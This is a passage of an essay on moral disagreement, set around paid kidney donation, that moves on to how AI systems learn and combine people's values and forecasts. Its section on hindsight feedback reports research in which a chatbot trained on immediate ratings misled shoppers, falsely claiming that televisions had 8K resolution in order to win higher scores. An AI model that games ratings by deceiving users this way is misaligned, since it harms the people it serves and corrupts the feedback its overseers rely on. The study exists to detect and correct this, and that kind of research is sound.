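Greene (2014) also argues, in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, that moral psychology supports certain forms of consequentialism, the theories that judge actions by their results. He compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in the situations they were designed for. He thinks people should rely on slower reasoning, which he associates with weighing results, when a problem is new, because evolution, culture and personal experience have not had time to produce good automatic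 reactions to it. On this view, Ben's revulsion at the sale of kidneys should count for little, because transplants have existed for less than a century. But slower reasoning also has to start from some judgment about what matters, and evolution presumably helped shape the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Ben has a reason to check his reaction carefully because the issue is new, but he can't work out what to value from its newness.

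Ann could still try a debunking argument on him. Perhaps he objects strongly when the agency pays a seller in cash, but much less when it gives a tax credit of the same value. If he agrees that the form of payment is irrelevant, he has to make the two judgments consistent. But if he thinks that cash turns a gift into a sale and a tax credit does not, Ann has only learned what he believes.

### The order of the cases

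A debunking argument is much stronger when everyone agrees that the factor influencing a judgment is irrelevant, such as the order in which someone reads two stories. People who read Footbridge first tend to judge Switch more harshly, while reading Switch first does little to make them more lenient about Footbridge.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise keeps the order of cases from affecting people's moral judgments. They gave pairs of cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected all three groups to a similar degree. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, on which it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect but not as a means. So some philosophers seem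 to have adjusted their principles to fit judgments that depended on the order of the cases.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case before answering. This did not shrink the effects, which were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

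The blog post *Morality Isn't Logical* raises a broader worry. Someone who has checked a mathematical proof needn't fear that another proof will establish the opposite, but moral arguments come with no such guarantee. A person thinking about fairness may just be wandering from one conclusion to the next, depending on which arguments they meet first. A commenter replied that the Pythagoreans also reasoned carelessly about numbers and split into rival camps, yet careful mathematics was still possible. This is a fair reply, but nobody has found a method of proof for ethics, as the Pythagoreans' successors did for mathematics.

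Order effects don't discredit every judgment about a simple case. Reading about a generous donor first won't make anyone approve of the gunman who demands a kidney. But if Ben's view of the rich woman's sale depends on whether he has just read about a debtor or an oil rig worker, he shouldn't give it much weight. He could check by judging her case on its own, then again a few weeks later after reading the others in a different order.

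### Is this payment coercion?

Now suppose that Ann and Ben agree about every simple case they can think of and every fact about the debtor's situation, including that he will lose his home if he refuses. They disagree only about whether the agency coerces him. The table compares his case with the clear cases of the gunman and the engineer.

| | Does refusing mean ruin? | Is the person making the proposal the source of the threat? | Is it coercion? |
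|---|---|---|---|
| A gunman demands a kidney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A company offers an engineer a bonus | No | No | No |
| The agency offers the debtor money | Yes | No | Disputed |

Ann thinks coercion requires a threat from the person making the proposal, while Ben thinks it is enough that the other person could not bear the consequences of refusing. Both rules fit every case Ann and Ben agree on, because the clear cases of coercion differ from the clear cases without it in both respects. Those cases therefore don't show which respect matters, and the two rules lead to opposite conclusions about the debtor.

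### Can facts and values be separated at all?

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that thick concepts like coercion make it impossible to sort all statements neatly into facts and values. His main example was "cruel". A parent who says that a child's teacher is cruel both describes and criticises the teacher.

Putnam thought that "cruel" can't be split into a neutral description and an expression of disapproval, because no neutral description picks out the right cases. "Causing great suffering" doesn't work, since surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics and were not cruel. People can also be cruel without causing any obvious pain, for example by luring a gifted young person into a dissolute life so that the gift goes to waste. To know whether a new case is cruel, a person has to understand the moral concern behind the word.

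If Putnam is right, dividing an argument into phases may seem hopeless. Nobody could test the prediction that the market "will treat sellers cruelly" without making a moral judgment.

However, Ann and Ben already have a description of this one offer that they both accept, so they don't need a neutral definition of cruelty or coercion that covers every possible case. The researchers who run the trial can likewise report how many sellers would otherwise have lost their homes, rather than how many were "coerced", and leave Ann and Ben to argue about the word. Putnam rejected the idea that every statement must be either a fact or a value, but he allowed that the distinction can be useful for particular purposes.

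This doesn't always work well. If Ben predicts that surgeons will come to treat sellers with contempt, researchers could count short appointments and unanswered questions, but he might reasonably say that these aren't what he meant. The researchers would then need observers who understand contempt, and Ann would have to trust the observers' judgment.

### Arguing about how to use a word

If Ann uses "coercion" only for threats, and Ben uses it for any proposal that a person can't realistically refuse, each could be right in their own sense of the word. They would then seem to have no real disagreement.

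David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (2013) that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree. Often they are using the word to promote a view about how people should use it, which Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation. One of their examples is an argument among sports fans over whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The fans can agree about every race the horse ran but disagree about whether "athlete" should include horses, and so about whether a horse should receive the admiration that goes with the word.

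In another of their examples, two people using different legal definitions argue about whether waterboarding is torture. If they swapped definitions they would swap answers, but the argument still matters because laws forbid torture and people think very differently about an interrogator once they call him a torturer. Whether something counts as coercion matters too. Consent given under coercion is not valid in medical law, so surgeons may not operate if the payment counts as coercion.

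Ann and Ben could therefore set the word aside and ask whether surgeons should accept the debtor's consent. This question is easier to discuss because they can raise points that a definition would leave out, such as whether a waiting period would help.

Defining "coercion" precisely wouldn't settle the matter for Ann and Ben. A commenter on *Morality Isn’t Logical* proposed exact definitions for words such as "fairness", much as biologists might define "dog" by its genome. The post's author replied that choosing such a definition takes a different kind of reasoning from applying it. Once Ann and Ben adopt "a threat to make someone worse off" as their definition, they can deduce that the agency's offer is not coercion, but they didn't choose the definition by deduction.

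Plunkett and Sundell don't claim that every dispute of this kind is about a word. Ben might believe he understands something about coercion that Ann has missed.

### Untypical members and moving boundaries

Since so much can depend on a word, people are tempted to treat the word as the whole argument. Scott Alexander warned against this in a 2012 essay on what he called the noncentral fallacy, which is putting something in a category because it technically belongs there and then reacting to it as if it were a typical member. His example is someone who opposes a statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did break the law, but people disapprove of criminals because criminals typically hurt others for their own gain, whereas King broke unjust laws to help people.

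Ben would make this mistake if he found a definition of coercion that covers the agency's offer and concluded that the offer is as bad as the gunman's demand. The gunman, unlike the agency, leaves his victim worse off than if they had never met. Ann would make the same mistake if she called the payment "a sale between consenting adults" and expected it to be as innocent as the sale of a bicycle. Alexander advises asking which features make the typical case good or bad, and whether the disputed case has them. An atypical case can still have them. For example, if the gunman's demand is wrong because his victim has no acceptable alternative, the debtor's case shares that feature.

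People can also shift the boundary of a category without deciding to. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and his colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some participants, the proportion of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the change or offered them money to stay consistent.

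Levari and his colleagues found the same pattern with threatening faces and ethical judgments. In the ethics study, participants acted as a committee reviewing proposals for scientific studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, the participants started to reject proposals they would previously have accepted.

This could happen in a kidney market. In the first year, inspectors might count sellers as coerced if creditors had threatened them with violence. Once the agency had stopped these threats, the inspectors might begin to count sellers whose relatives had merely urged them to go ahead. The number of coerced sellers in the annual report could then stay the same while conditions improved, and Ann and Ben would both be wrong to conclude that nothing had changed.

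A society that has ended the worst abuses may reasonably widen the category to include lesser ones. But comparing figures from different years can mislead people who don't notice that the standard has changed. The inspectors could check for this by mixing some old case files in with the new ones and seeing whether they classify the old ones as they did before.

### From firm cases to disputed ones

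One way to make progress with the debtor is to look for further cases. DeGrazia (2023), in *Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, argues that ethicists seldom persuade people by applying a general theory, because people are usually less sure of any theory than of some specific judgments. A good argument starts from a norm the other person already holds firmly, then adds a new idea, argument or piece of information that leads to a less obvious conclusion.

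DeGrazia's first example is Thomson's defence of abortion. In her story, you wake up in a hospital and find that a famous violinist will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Most people firmly believe that you may disconnect yourself. Thomson's new idea is that an unwanted pregnancy resembles this situation in the ways that matter, so a woman may end it even if the fetus is a person.

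People who share the judgment about the violinist can still reject the conclusion. They may say that a pregnant woman usually took a risk that you did not take, or that abortion kills the fetus while disconnecting the violinist only lets him die. Thomson answered the first objection with another story, in which seeds that grow into people drift in through a window despite a screen. But every such story differs from pregnancy in some way that a critic can call important.

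Ann and Ben can at least find cases where their rules give different answers. A surgeon tells a patient that she will die without an operation. The patient can't reasonably refuse, but nobody thinks the surgeon coerces her, so Ben's rule is too broad. He could reply that the surgeon asks only for what will save her. A better comparison would be a boatman who agrees to rescue a drowning man only if he signs over his house. Ann agrees that the boatman acts very badly, but she would call it exploitation rather than coercion.

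Ann's rule has problems too. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, and who one day offers to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal improves the slave's options compared with what would otherwise happen, but it is clearly coercive, because the owner has no right to beat the slave. So whether a proposal is a threat or an offer seems to depend on whether one compares it with what would otherwise happen or with what the person is entitled to.

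This gives Ann and Ben a more specific question to discuss, which is whether the state owes its citizens protection from homelessness. If it does, the agency is asking the debtor to give up a kidney for help he should have received anyway, and its offer begins to resemble the slave owner's. If it doesn't, the offer is more like the engineer's bonus. Ann and Ben may never have noticed that they disagree about this, because none of their earlier cases raised it.

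DeGrazia suggests testing an answer by its "ripple effects", its implications for closely related beliefs. If Ben decides that any offer to a person facing eviction is coercive, he has to say the same about a job offer. He may accept that, or limit his rule to offers that involve the body, in which case he has to explain why an operation differs from dangerous work on an oil rig. DeGrazia treats firm judgments as provisional fixed points.

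Even a long list of shared cases fits more than one rule, so agreement on all of them doesn't guarantee agreement on the next. If one rule is much simpler or has far fewer odd implications, Ann and Ben may both come to prefer it. But if two rules do about equally well, Ann and Ben could each be consistent and still classify the debtor differently, in which case their disagreement might be radical.

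### Which parts of classification are factual?

Classifying a case usually involves some facts that people haven't agreed on yet. DeGrazia's list of good arguments includes one that relied almost entirely on facts. In 1989, Steffie Woolhandler and David Himmelstein started from two goals that most Americans shared, health care for everyone and limits on spending. They used data from Canada to argue that the United States could achieve the first without raising its health budget. Many readers had held the factual belief that the two goals conflicted.

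The table about the debtor also contains factual questions. Whether refusing means ruin depends on what his creditors would do and whether he could get help elsewhere. Whether the agency is the source of the threat depends partly on past events. If officials had cut emergency aid to debtors in order to recruit more sellers, Ann would have to classify the offer as coercion under her own rule. Ann and Ben agreed on all of this for one imaginary debtor, but thousands of real sellers would differ on these points, and only investigation can show how many are in his position.

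How people use the word is another factual matter. A survey could find that most English speakers apply "coercion" only to threats. That finding would matter to a lawyer interpreting a statute that uses the word, but Ben could accept it and still argue that people ought to use the word more broadly.

Evidence is most useful once someone has said what makes the clear cases objectionable. Ben may think that coercion is bad because it stops people from weighing their options properly, and that a large enough payment does the same. Researchers can test whether payment has this effect. Halpern and colleagues (2010), in *Regulated Payments for Living Kidney Donation*, asked 342 people in Philadelphia how willing they would be to give a kidney at different levels of payment and risk. Higher payments made people more willing, but did not make them give less weight to the risk, and did not influence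 poorer people more than richer ones.

The choices were hypothetical, and presumably few of the participants were about to lose their homes, so Ben could ask for a study of people who are. But if that study got the same result, he would have to give up this reason for calling the payment coercion. He might then argue that the state owed the debtor help without asking for a kidney in return, a claim that no study of how sellers make decisions could test.

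## Should an AI system learn people's verdicts or the values behind them?

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developers train the system to give answers that the program scores highly. If the answers are about payment for kidneys, the program learns to predict people's verdicts on it. But Ann's verdict depends on both her values and her forecast of a 0.7 chance of success. If her forecast is wrong, a system trained on her verdict learns the mistake along with her values, and the data don't separate the two.

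*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people say they want accurate answers to ordinary factual questions, but tend to give higher ratings to answers that feel right given what they already believe. A system trained on their ratings then reproduces their misconceptions.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an AI agent's capabilities significantly affected which behaviour they preferred. For example, someone who thinks a robot will fall off a narrow bridge might prefer that it take the long way round, even if they want it to arrive quickly.

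### Different people behind the same verdict

Each of the four people in this table gives the proposal a value of +4. The last column shows the value each would give it if a trial convinced them that the chance of success was 0.4.

| | Chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Value now | Value at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.7 | +10 | −10 | +4 | −2 |
| A more hopeful person who cares less | 0.9 | +5 | −5 | +4 | −1 |
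| Someone who thinks failure is no worse than present law | 0.4 | +10 | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Someone who wants the market to fail | 0.3 | −10 | +10 | +4 | +2 |

A system that had learned only that all four approve could not predict that two of them would change sides. It could learn more by asking whether they would approve at different chances of success. Ann would approve above 0.5, the third person at any chance above zero, and the fourth only below 0.5. This works only if people's answers follow from their values in a sensible way.

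Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an AI system cannot infer what someone wants from their behaviour without some assumption of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which covers everything that leads from those wants to actions, including biases and false beliefs. They also suppose that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer cannot help. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour, because whatever Ann wants, there is a possible planner that would make her act exactly as she does.

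Preferring simple explanations would not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann found that some of these are among the simplest, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes each explanation. One is that Ann wants nothing and merely acts as she does. Another is that she values each of her actions for its own sake and is perfectly rational. A sensible explanation would have to describe her real goals and her particular errors, which probably takes a much longer program. Even if the system found the sensible explanation, there would be an opposite one of about the same length, in which Ann wants patients to die and reliably acts against her own wishes.

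Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". To cross it, a system needs what they call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to pursue them. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people must share such assumptions to agree as often as they do about what others want and when others are being irrational. Ben believes Ann when she says she wants patients to live, although a strange enough theory could explain away her statement, like any other behaviour. The theorem doesn't prevent an AI system from learning Ann's values, but someone has to choose the assumptions it uses to interpret her.

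The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that no training method avoids the moral question of what to align AI with. If a system learned by imitating a moral expert, someone would have to choose the expert, and if it learned from the behaviour of millions of people, someone would have to decide whether to include sociopaths. People can also be mistaken about what is right, so even a perfect record of their choices would not show what anyone ought to do.

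### What researchers assume about beliefs

Economists face the same difficulty, having long tried to infer people's preferences from their choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that choices don't determine both preferences and beliefs without further assumptions. Economists therefore often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

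This assumption can lead the system to misjudge Ann's values when she is wrong about the facts. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.4 and the system assumes that Ann knows this. Since she supports the market, the system must conclude that 0.4G is greater than 0.6L, where G is how good success is to her and L is how bad failure is. It would then conclude that she minds failure less than two-thirds as much as she values success. In fact she minds failure as much as she values success, but she underestimates the chance of failure.

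Researchers can also do the reverse by assuming the values to infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. If a player serves in a direction that doesn't give the best chance of winning, researchers can attribute the choice to a false belief about which serves work. Assuming the players' values is reasonable in tennis, but nobody could assume Ben's values in an argument about what they are.

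Some recent methods allow for false beliefs without assuming the values. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person compares short clips of the robot moving on a grid, and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. They therefore prefer a clip in which it moves left. A system that assumed their beliefs were correct would infer that they wanted something at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead suppose that people score each clip like this:

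score = reward during the clip + reward expected afterwards

The person's false belief affects only the second term, so the system can learn both terms from the comparisons and keep only the first as a record of the person's goals.

Marklund and Van Roy proved that this recovers the right goals if a reward function can represent what the person wants, and if the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person must also imagine that events in a clip don't affect how things go in the long run. Ben wouldn't meet this last condition in the case of the kidney market, because he fears that a few years of payment could end free donation for good.

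If a system knows what a person believes, it can correct for those beliefs when it infers their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) identifies when a known model of an evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover that person's values. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which studies evaluators who see only part of what a system did, notes that beliefs differ between evaluators. But it also proves that small errors in the beliefs a system attributes to someone cause only small errors in the values it infers. So asking Ann for her forecast would help even if she could give only a rough number.

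All of these methods still need a model of how people's wants and beliefs produce their choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think this relationship is too complex for any simple model to capture fully.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another approach is to ask what people would choose if they weren't mistaken. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

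Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together, wherever their wishes would then agree. Knowing more would correct the prediction phase. Thinking faster could help with classification, since Ann and Ben might think of cases that their rules for coercion handle badly. Becoming the people they wish they were could change how they judge simple cases.

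Yudkowsky later described several ways people can be wrong about their own morality. Someone who opposes abortion might have false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, or might have defined "person" while confused about consciousness. Or a religious upbringing might still influence their judgment even though they no longer accept it as a reason. A medical study could correct only the first of these mistakes.

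More knowledge may change values as well as beliefs. Suppose Ben spends a year working with dialysis patients. His forecast doesn't change, but he comes to value a successful market at +8 instead of +4. With an agreed 0.6 chance of success, the proposal's expected value for him would rise from −1.6 to +0.8, and he would support it. A year with people who regretted selling a kidney might have lowered his value instead, and either change could be described as a better understanding of what is at stake.

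The order in which he had these experiences could also matter, since each may affect what he notices in the next. Yudkowsky recognised a version of this problem. If Fred came from an isolated society that had never heard of AI, he would need years of education before he could say how to build one, and different possible future Freds would give different answers. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". "Distance" is his term for how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. When spread and distance are large, the AI should be reluctant to act on what the future Freds want, but more willing to heed their warnings.

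These measures are sensibly cautious, though Yudkowsky called them ad hoc. They require the AI to hold back when Ben's possible future selves disagree, but they don't specify which experiences count as learning more. Someone still has to decide whether a year on a dialysis ward would inform Ben or merely influence him.

Full information may also leave bad aims unchanged. Gabriel notes that, on Hume's view, people can be fully informed and good at choosing means to their ends, and still want to harm others. He adds that a system that replaces people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were informed has to apply a corrective filter to what it observes instead of simply learning from it.

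*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden shared goal to discover. It holds that people have the detailed, particular morality of their own culture. This is a reason to doubt that different people's wishes would converge, but it has less force against correcting one person's mistake about a diamond. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not go beyond changes the friend would readily agree to. Many corrections in the prediction phase meet this standard. Ann, for example, would readily agree that she wants her verdict to depend on the true chance of success.

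### Predicting a surgeon's corrected judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, apply this idea to the smaller problem of deciding who should receive a donated kidney. A transplant surgeon told them about being woken at three in the morning to choose a patient within minutes, with no time to read the charts. They propose an AI system that would predict what the surgeon would say if well informed, clear-headed and unbiased. The surgeon would still decide, but could stop and think if the prediction differed from their first choice.

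To build such a system, researchers would first ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should and should not matter. They would then show people pairs of patients who differ in these features and ask which patient should get the kidney. Participants could also choose to flip a coin, which would show that they see no important difference between the two. The researchers would then use machine learning to model how each person weighs the features, based on these answers.

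The next step is to correct the model. Researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and comparing their choices. They would measure confusion by describing patients by three, six or nine features and checking whether someone's priorities change as the comparison gets more complicated. They would reduce bias by hiding features that participants agree should not count, such as race, and watching for other features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes.

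People may favour a younger patient for a kidney because they expect that patient to live longer with it, or because they think the young deserve priority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest varying age and life expectancy independently, which would separate the forecast from the value. If someone stops favouring the younger patient once both have the same life expectancy, age mattered to them only as a way to predict survival.

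The method mainly corrects the prediction phase, along with some confusion and bias in the other two phases, and leaves the remaining moral disagreements in place. In early surveys, most participants agreed that urgency should matter and that religion should not, but disagreed about whether a criminal record or the number of a patient's dependants should. Even people who agree that patients should bear some responsibility for causing their own disease might disagree about whether an alcoholic's drinking was voluntary enough to count.

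Someone also has to choose which information to provide. The surgeon's choice could change if they learned of a patient's criminal record or heard the patient's daughter crying in the corridor. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that a change counts as an improvement if the new information is relevant and the person sees it as relevant. This rule is good for facts such as the chance that a transplant will fail, but less helpful for the criminal record, because whether it is relevant is part of the moral dispute.

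Measuring only how people's choices change also wouldn't show why they changed. If more information about dialysis made participants favour the patient who had waited longest, they might have learned that long dialysis shortens lives, or they might have come to care more about how long a patient had spent on dialysis. Researchers could ask participants for a forecast before and after giving them the information, as Guess and Coppock did for belief in deterrence.

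Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite Justice Marshall's claim about the death penalty as a precedent for working out what better-informed people would say. They say that a 1976 study confirmed the claim, but later experiments had mixed results. Those results make it more important to test predictions about informed people on people who are actually informed. When Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg published their proposal in 2021, they had not tested all of its steps.

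### Feedback after the consequences

People can also judge an action after seeing what it led to. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary human feedback often depends on a person's forecast of the outcome, which the AI system can influence. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot for help choosing a television and rate the conversation before the television arrives. The chatbot can earn a higher rating by making the customer too hopeful about the television.

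Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating:

1. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, if anything.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as whether the television has the resolution the user needed.
3. An evaluator sees this outcome and then compares the service with another chatbot's.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these comparisons in the usual way.

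The simulation must not depend on what the chatbot said. In the notation of the kidney example, ordinary feedback reflects pG − (1 − p)L, where p is Ann's forecast after the conversation. If a chatbot persuaded her that the market had a 95% chance of success, she would value the proposal at +9. If she instead rated simulated successes and failures one at a time, and the market succeeded in 40% of the simulations, her ratings would average −2. The method therefore resembles a swap test, in which Ann keeps her own values and adopts the simulator's forecast.

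Liang and colleagues tested hindsight feedback on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, using fairly small language models. During training, another language model gave both the hindsight feedback and the immediate feedback they compared it with. They scored each user's result as −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, with a full 1 if it was at the lowest available price. In one set of simulated shopping tests, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback got almost perfect satisfaction ratings, but its users averaged −0.71. With hindsight feedback, the average was 0.18.

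They then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the result | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings barely showed that one was much worse for them. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none did.

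The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the incentive to mislead. When Liang and colleagues replaced it with the chatbot's own, weaker underlying model, the average score in the simulated tests fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Even if the simulator is wrong about televisions, the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating to a customer if the exaggeration doesn't affect the simulated outcome.

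Accuracy matters much more for a kidney market. A simulated outcome is a prediction, and Ann and Ben would disagree about which simulator to use. If the simulator made the market succeed 90% of the time when the true figure was 40%, Ann's ratings would average +8. She would be judging a market that doesn't exist, even though no chatbot had manipulated her. In the shopping tests, a list of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable, but no such list exists for what will happen to sellers over thirty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events would need more elaborate simulations.

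Hindsight feedback corrects only errors of prediction. The shoppers' requirements were fixed in advance, so the experiments involved no moral disagreement. Hindsight can even make values harder to infer. Gabriel, citing the economist Amartya Sen, warns that people who have had hard lives may adapt to them and come to expect little. A seller in constant pain might say five years later that the sale turned out fine, but Ben could reasonably doubt that this shows the pain was unimportant.

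### Recording forecasts and values separately

If the parts of a judgment need different corrections, it makes sense to collect them separately. For the factual part, *Position* proposes that developers measure accuracy with forecasting scores and calibration tests instead of raters' approval. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. These measures would work well for predictions about next year's transplants, but much less well for predictions about kidney disease decades later, because no scores would be available in time.

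Researchers have begun to separate beliefs from preferences in AI systems themselves. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the beliefs a language model reports with the preferences that best explain its choices, and attributes bad results to factual errors or misaligned preferences. If a model recommended a disastrous kidney policy, the comparison could help its developers decide whether to improve its forecasts or its goals. The method describes only the model's observable behaviour, so it doesn't avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

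In the simple-case phase, researchers can stipulate the facts of each outcome and ask people to judge it. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) recommend collecting moral intuitions, or quick and confident moral judgments, instead of the preferences people reveal in daily life. Researchers would gather these intuitions in controlled experiments, filter out biases, and ask what justifies the remaining intuitions. They need to filter because a quick and confident judgment can still depend on something as trivial as the order in which cases are presented.

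The classification phase is the hardest to record as a number. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preference data record the result of moral reasoning but not the reasoning. If Ben only ranks present law above payment, the data don't show that he objects to coercion. If the system also records his reason, it can find out what he means by "coercion" by asking him about the surgeon whose patient will die without an operation, or the boatman who demands a house for a rescue.

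An AI system that advises people about policy should therefore learn their values where it can ask about them separately, and base its forecasts on the best available evidence. It should also keep their verdicts. Suppose Ben says the market has a 0.7 chance of success, and that success would be worth +10 and failure −10. The formula gives the proposal a score of +4, but he opposes it. A system that had discarded his verdict would report that he supports payment. He may have made a mistake, but it is at least as likely that the questions left out something he cares about, or that he doesn't think such things can be weighed at all. The system could show him the mismatch and ask about it. Ben might then add the missing objection or decide that he supports payment after all.

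## How can one AI system serve people whose predictions differ?

Suppose an AI system advises the kidney agency on behalf of the whole country. Even if it has learned each person's forecasts and values separately, it still has to combine them. This can be hard even when everyone gives the same verdict, since people sometimes want the same action because they predict opposite results.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. If he gives himself a chance p of winning, the duel is worth p − 5(1 − p) to him, which is positive only if p is above about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both want to fight. They can't both be right, because their chances of winning must add up to 100%. If they agreed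 on the odds, at least one would back out.

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", where people agree on what to do but not on why. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) gives the example of a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect an influx of foreign goods and ideas to end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they expect only a little extra trade, which will leave intact a way of life they value. Whichever prediction is right, some of them will get something they didn't want.

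The same could happen with kidneys. Carl, like the person in the earlier table who wanted the market to fail, supports payment because he hopes a disaster will discredit the sale of organs for good. Ann would support payment only if its chance of success was above 0.5, and Carl only if it was below 0.5, so no shared forecast would lead both to support it.

Mongin challenges the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. He argues that a person's preference alone gives no one else a reason to act, so an adviser has to look at the reasons behind it. When people share a preference for conflicting reasons, the adviser has no basis for endorsing or opposing it.

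This doesn't mean that an AI system should override a vote. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the democratic principle that citizens may decide for themselves, and doesn't think spurious agreement undermines democracy. If Ann and Carl both vote for payment, both votes count. But an adviser who reported that "everyone agrees" would mislead the government, which ought to know that one of the two would change sides after a good trial.

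Agreement between people with different forecasts isn't always spurious. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose that a unanimous preference should count if a single forecast could justify it for everyone. They reason that tastes can't be wrong, whereas people with incompatible beliefs can't all be right. Suppose that Ann's neighbour gives the market a 0.9 chance of success and also supports it at any chance above 0.5. Their agreement passes the test because, despite their different forecasts, both would support the market at 0.8. Ann and Carl's agreement fails because no single forecast could justify it for both of them.

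### Averaging beliefs and values separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler suggest that society should have to follow a unanimous preference only when people agree on the probabilities. They proved that society's values must then be a weighted sum of individual values, and its beliefs a weighted average of individual beliefs. With equal weights, the duel has an average value of −2 whoever wins, because the winner gets 1 and the loser −5. So the duel is worse than no duel, although both men want it.

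If the system weights Ann and Ben equally, it averages their probabilities of success, 0.7 and 0.4, to get 0.55. Success is worth +10 to Ann and +4 to Ben, an average of +7, and both value failure at −10. The proposal is therefore worth 0.55 × 7 − 0.45 × 10 = −0.65, so the system would advise against it for now. A good trial result could change that advice by raising the forecast, without anyone revising their values.

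Averaging forecasts can give a badly wrong answer, however, when people have seen different evidence. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose that 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and that both people draw white. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each says 10%, and the average is 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, since anyone who drew black would have said 90%. The total is therefore two, so the probability that it is even is 100%.

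Before averaging people's forecasts, a system should find out why they hold them. If Ann has seen clinic records and Ben has seen debt records, the system should combine the records. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related criticism that the rule Gilboa and his colleagues proposed can require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. Averaging makes more sense for disagreements that remain after people have shared what they know.

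### Should accurate forecasters gain influence?

Ben may not want to hand decisions to a system that uses an average forecast he considers too optimistic. One alternative is to judge the system's plan by each person's own beliefs. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Critch (2017) works out what this would require for two parties who may build a machine to act for both of them. They want a Pareto optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own beliefs.

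Critch proved that such a machine has to use each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It also has to shift the weight it gives to each party's values according to how probable that party thought the machine's observations were.

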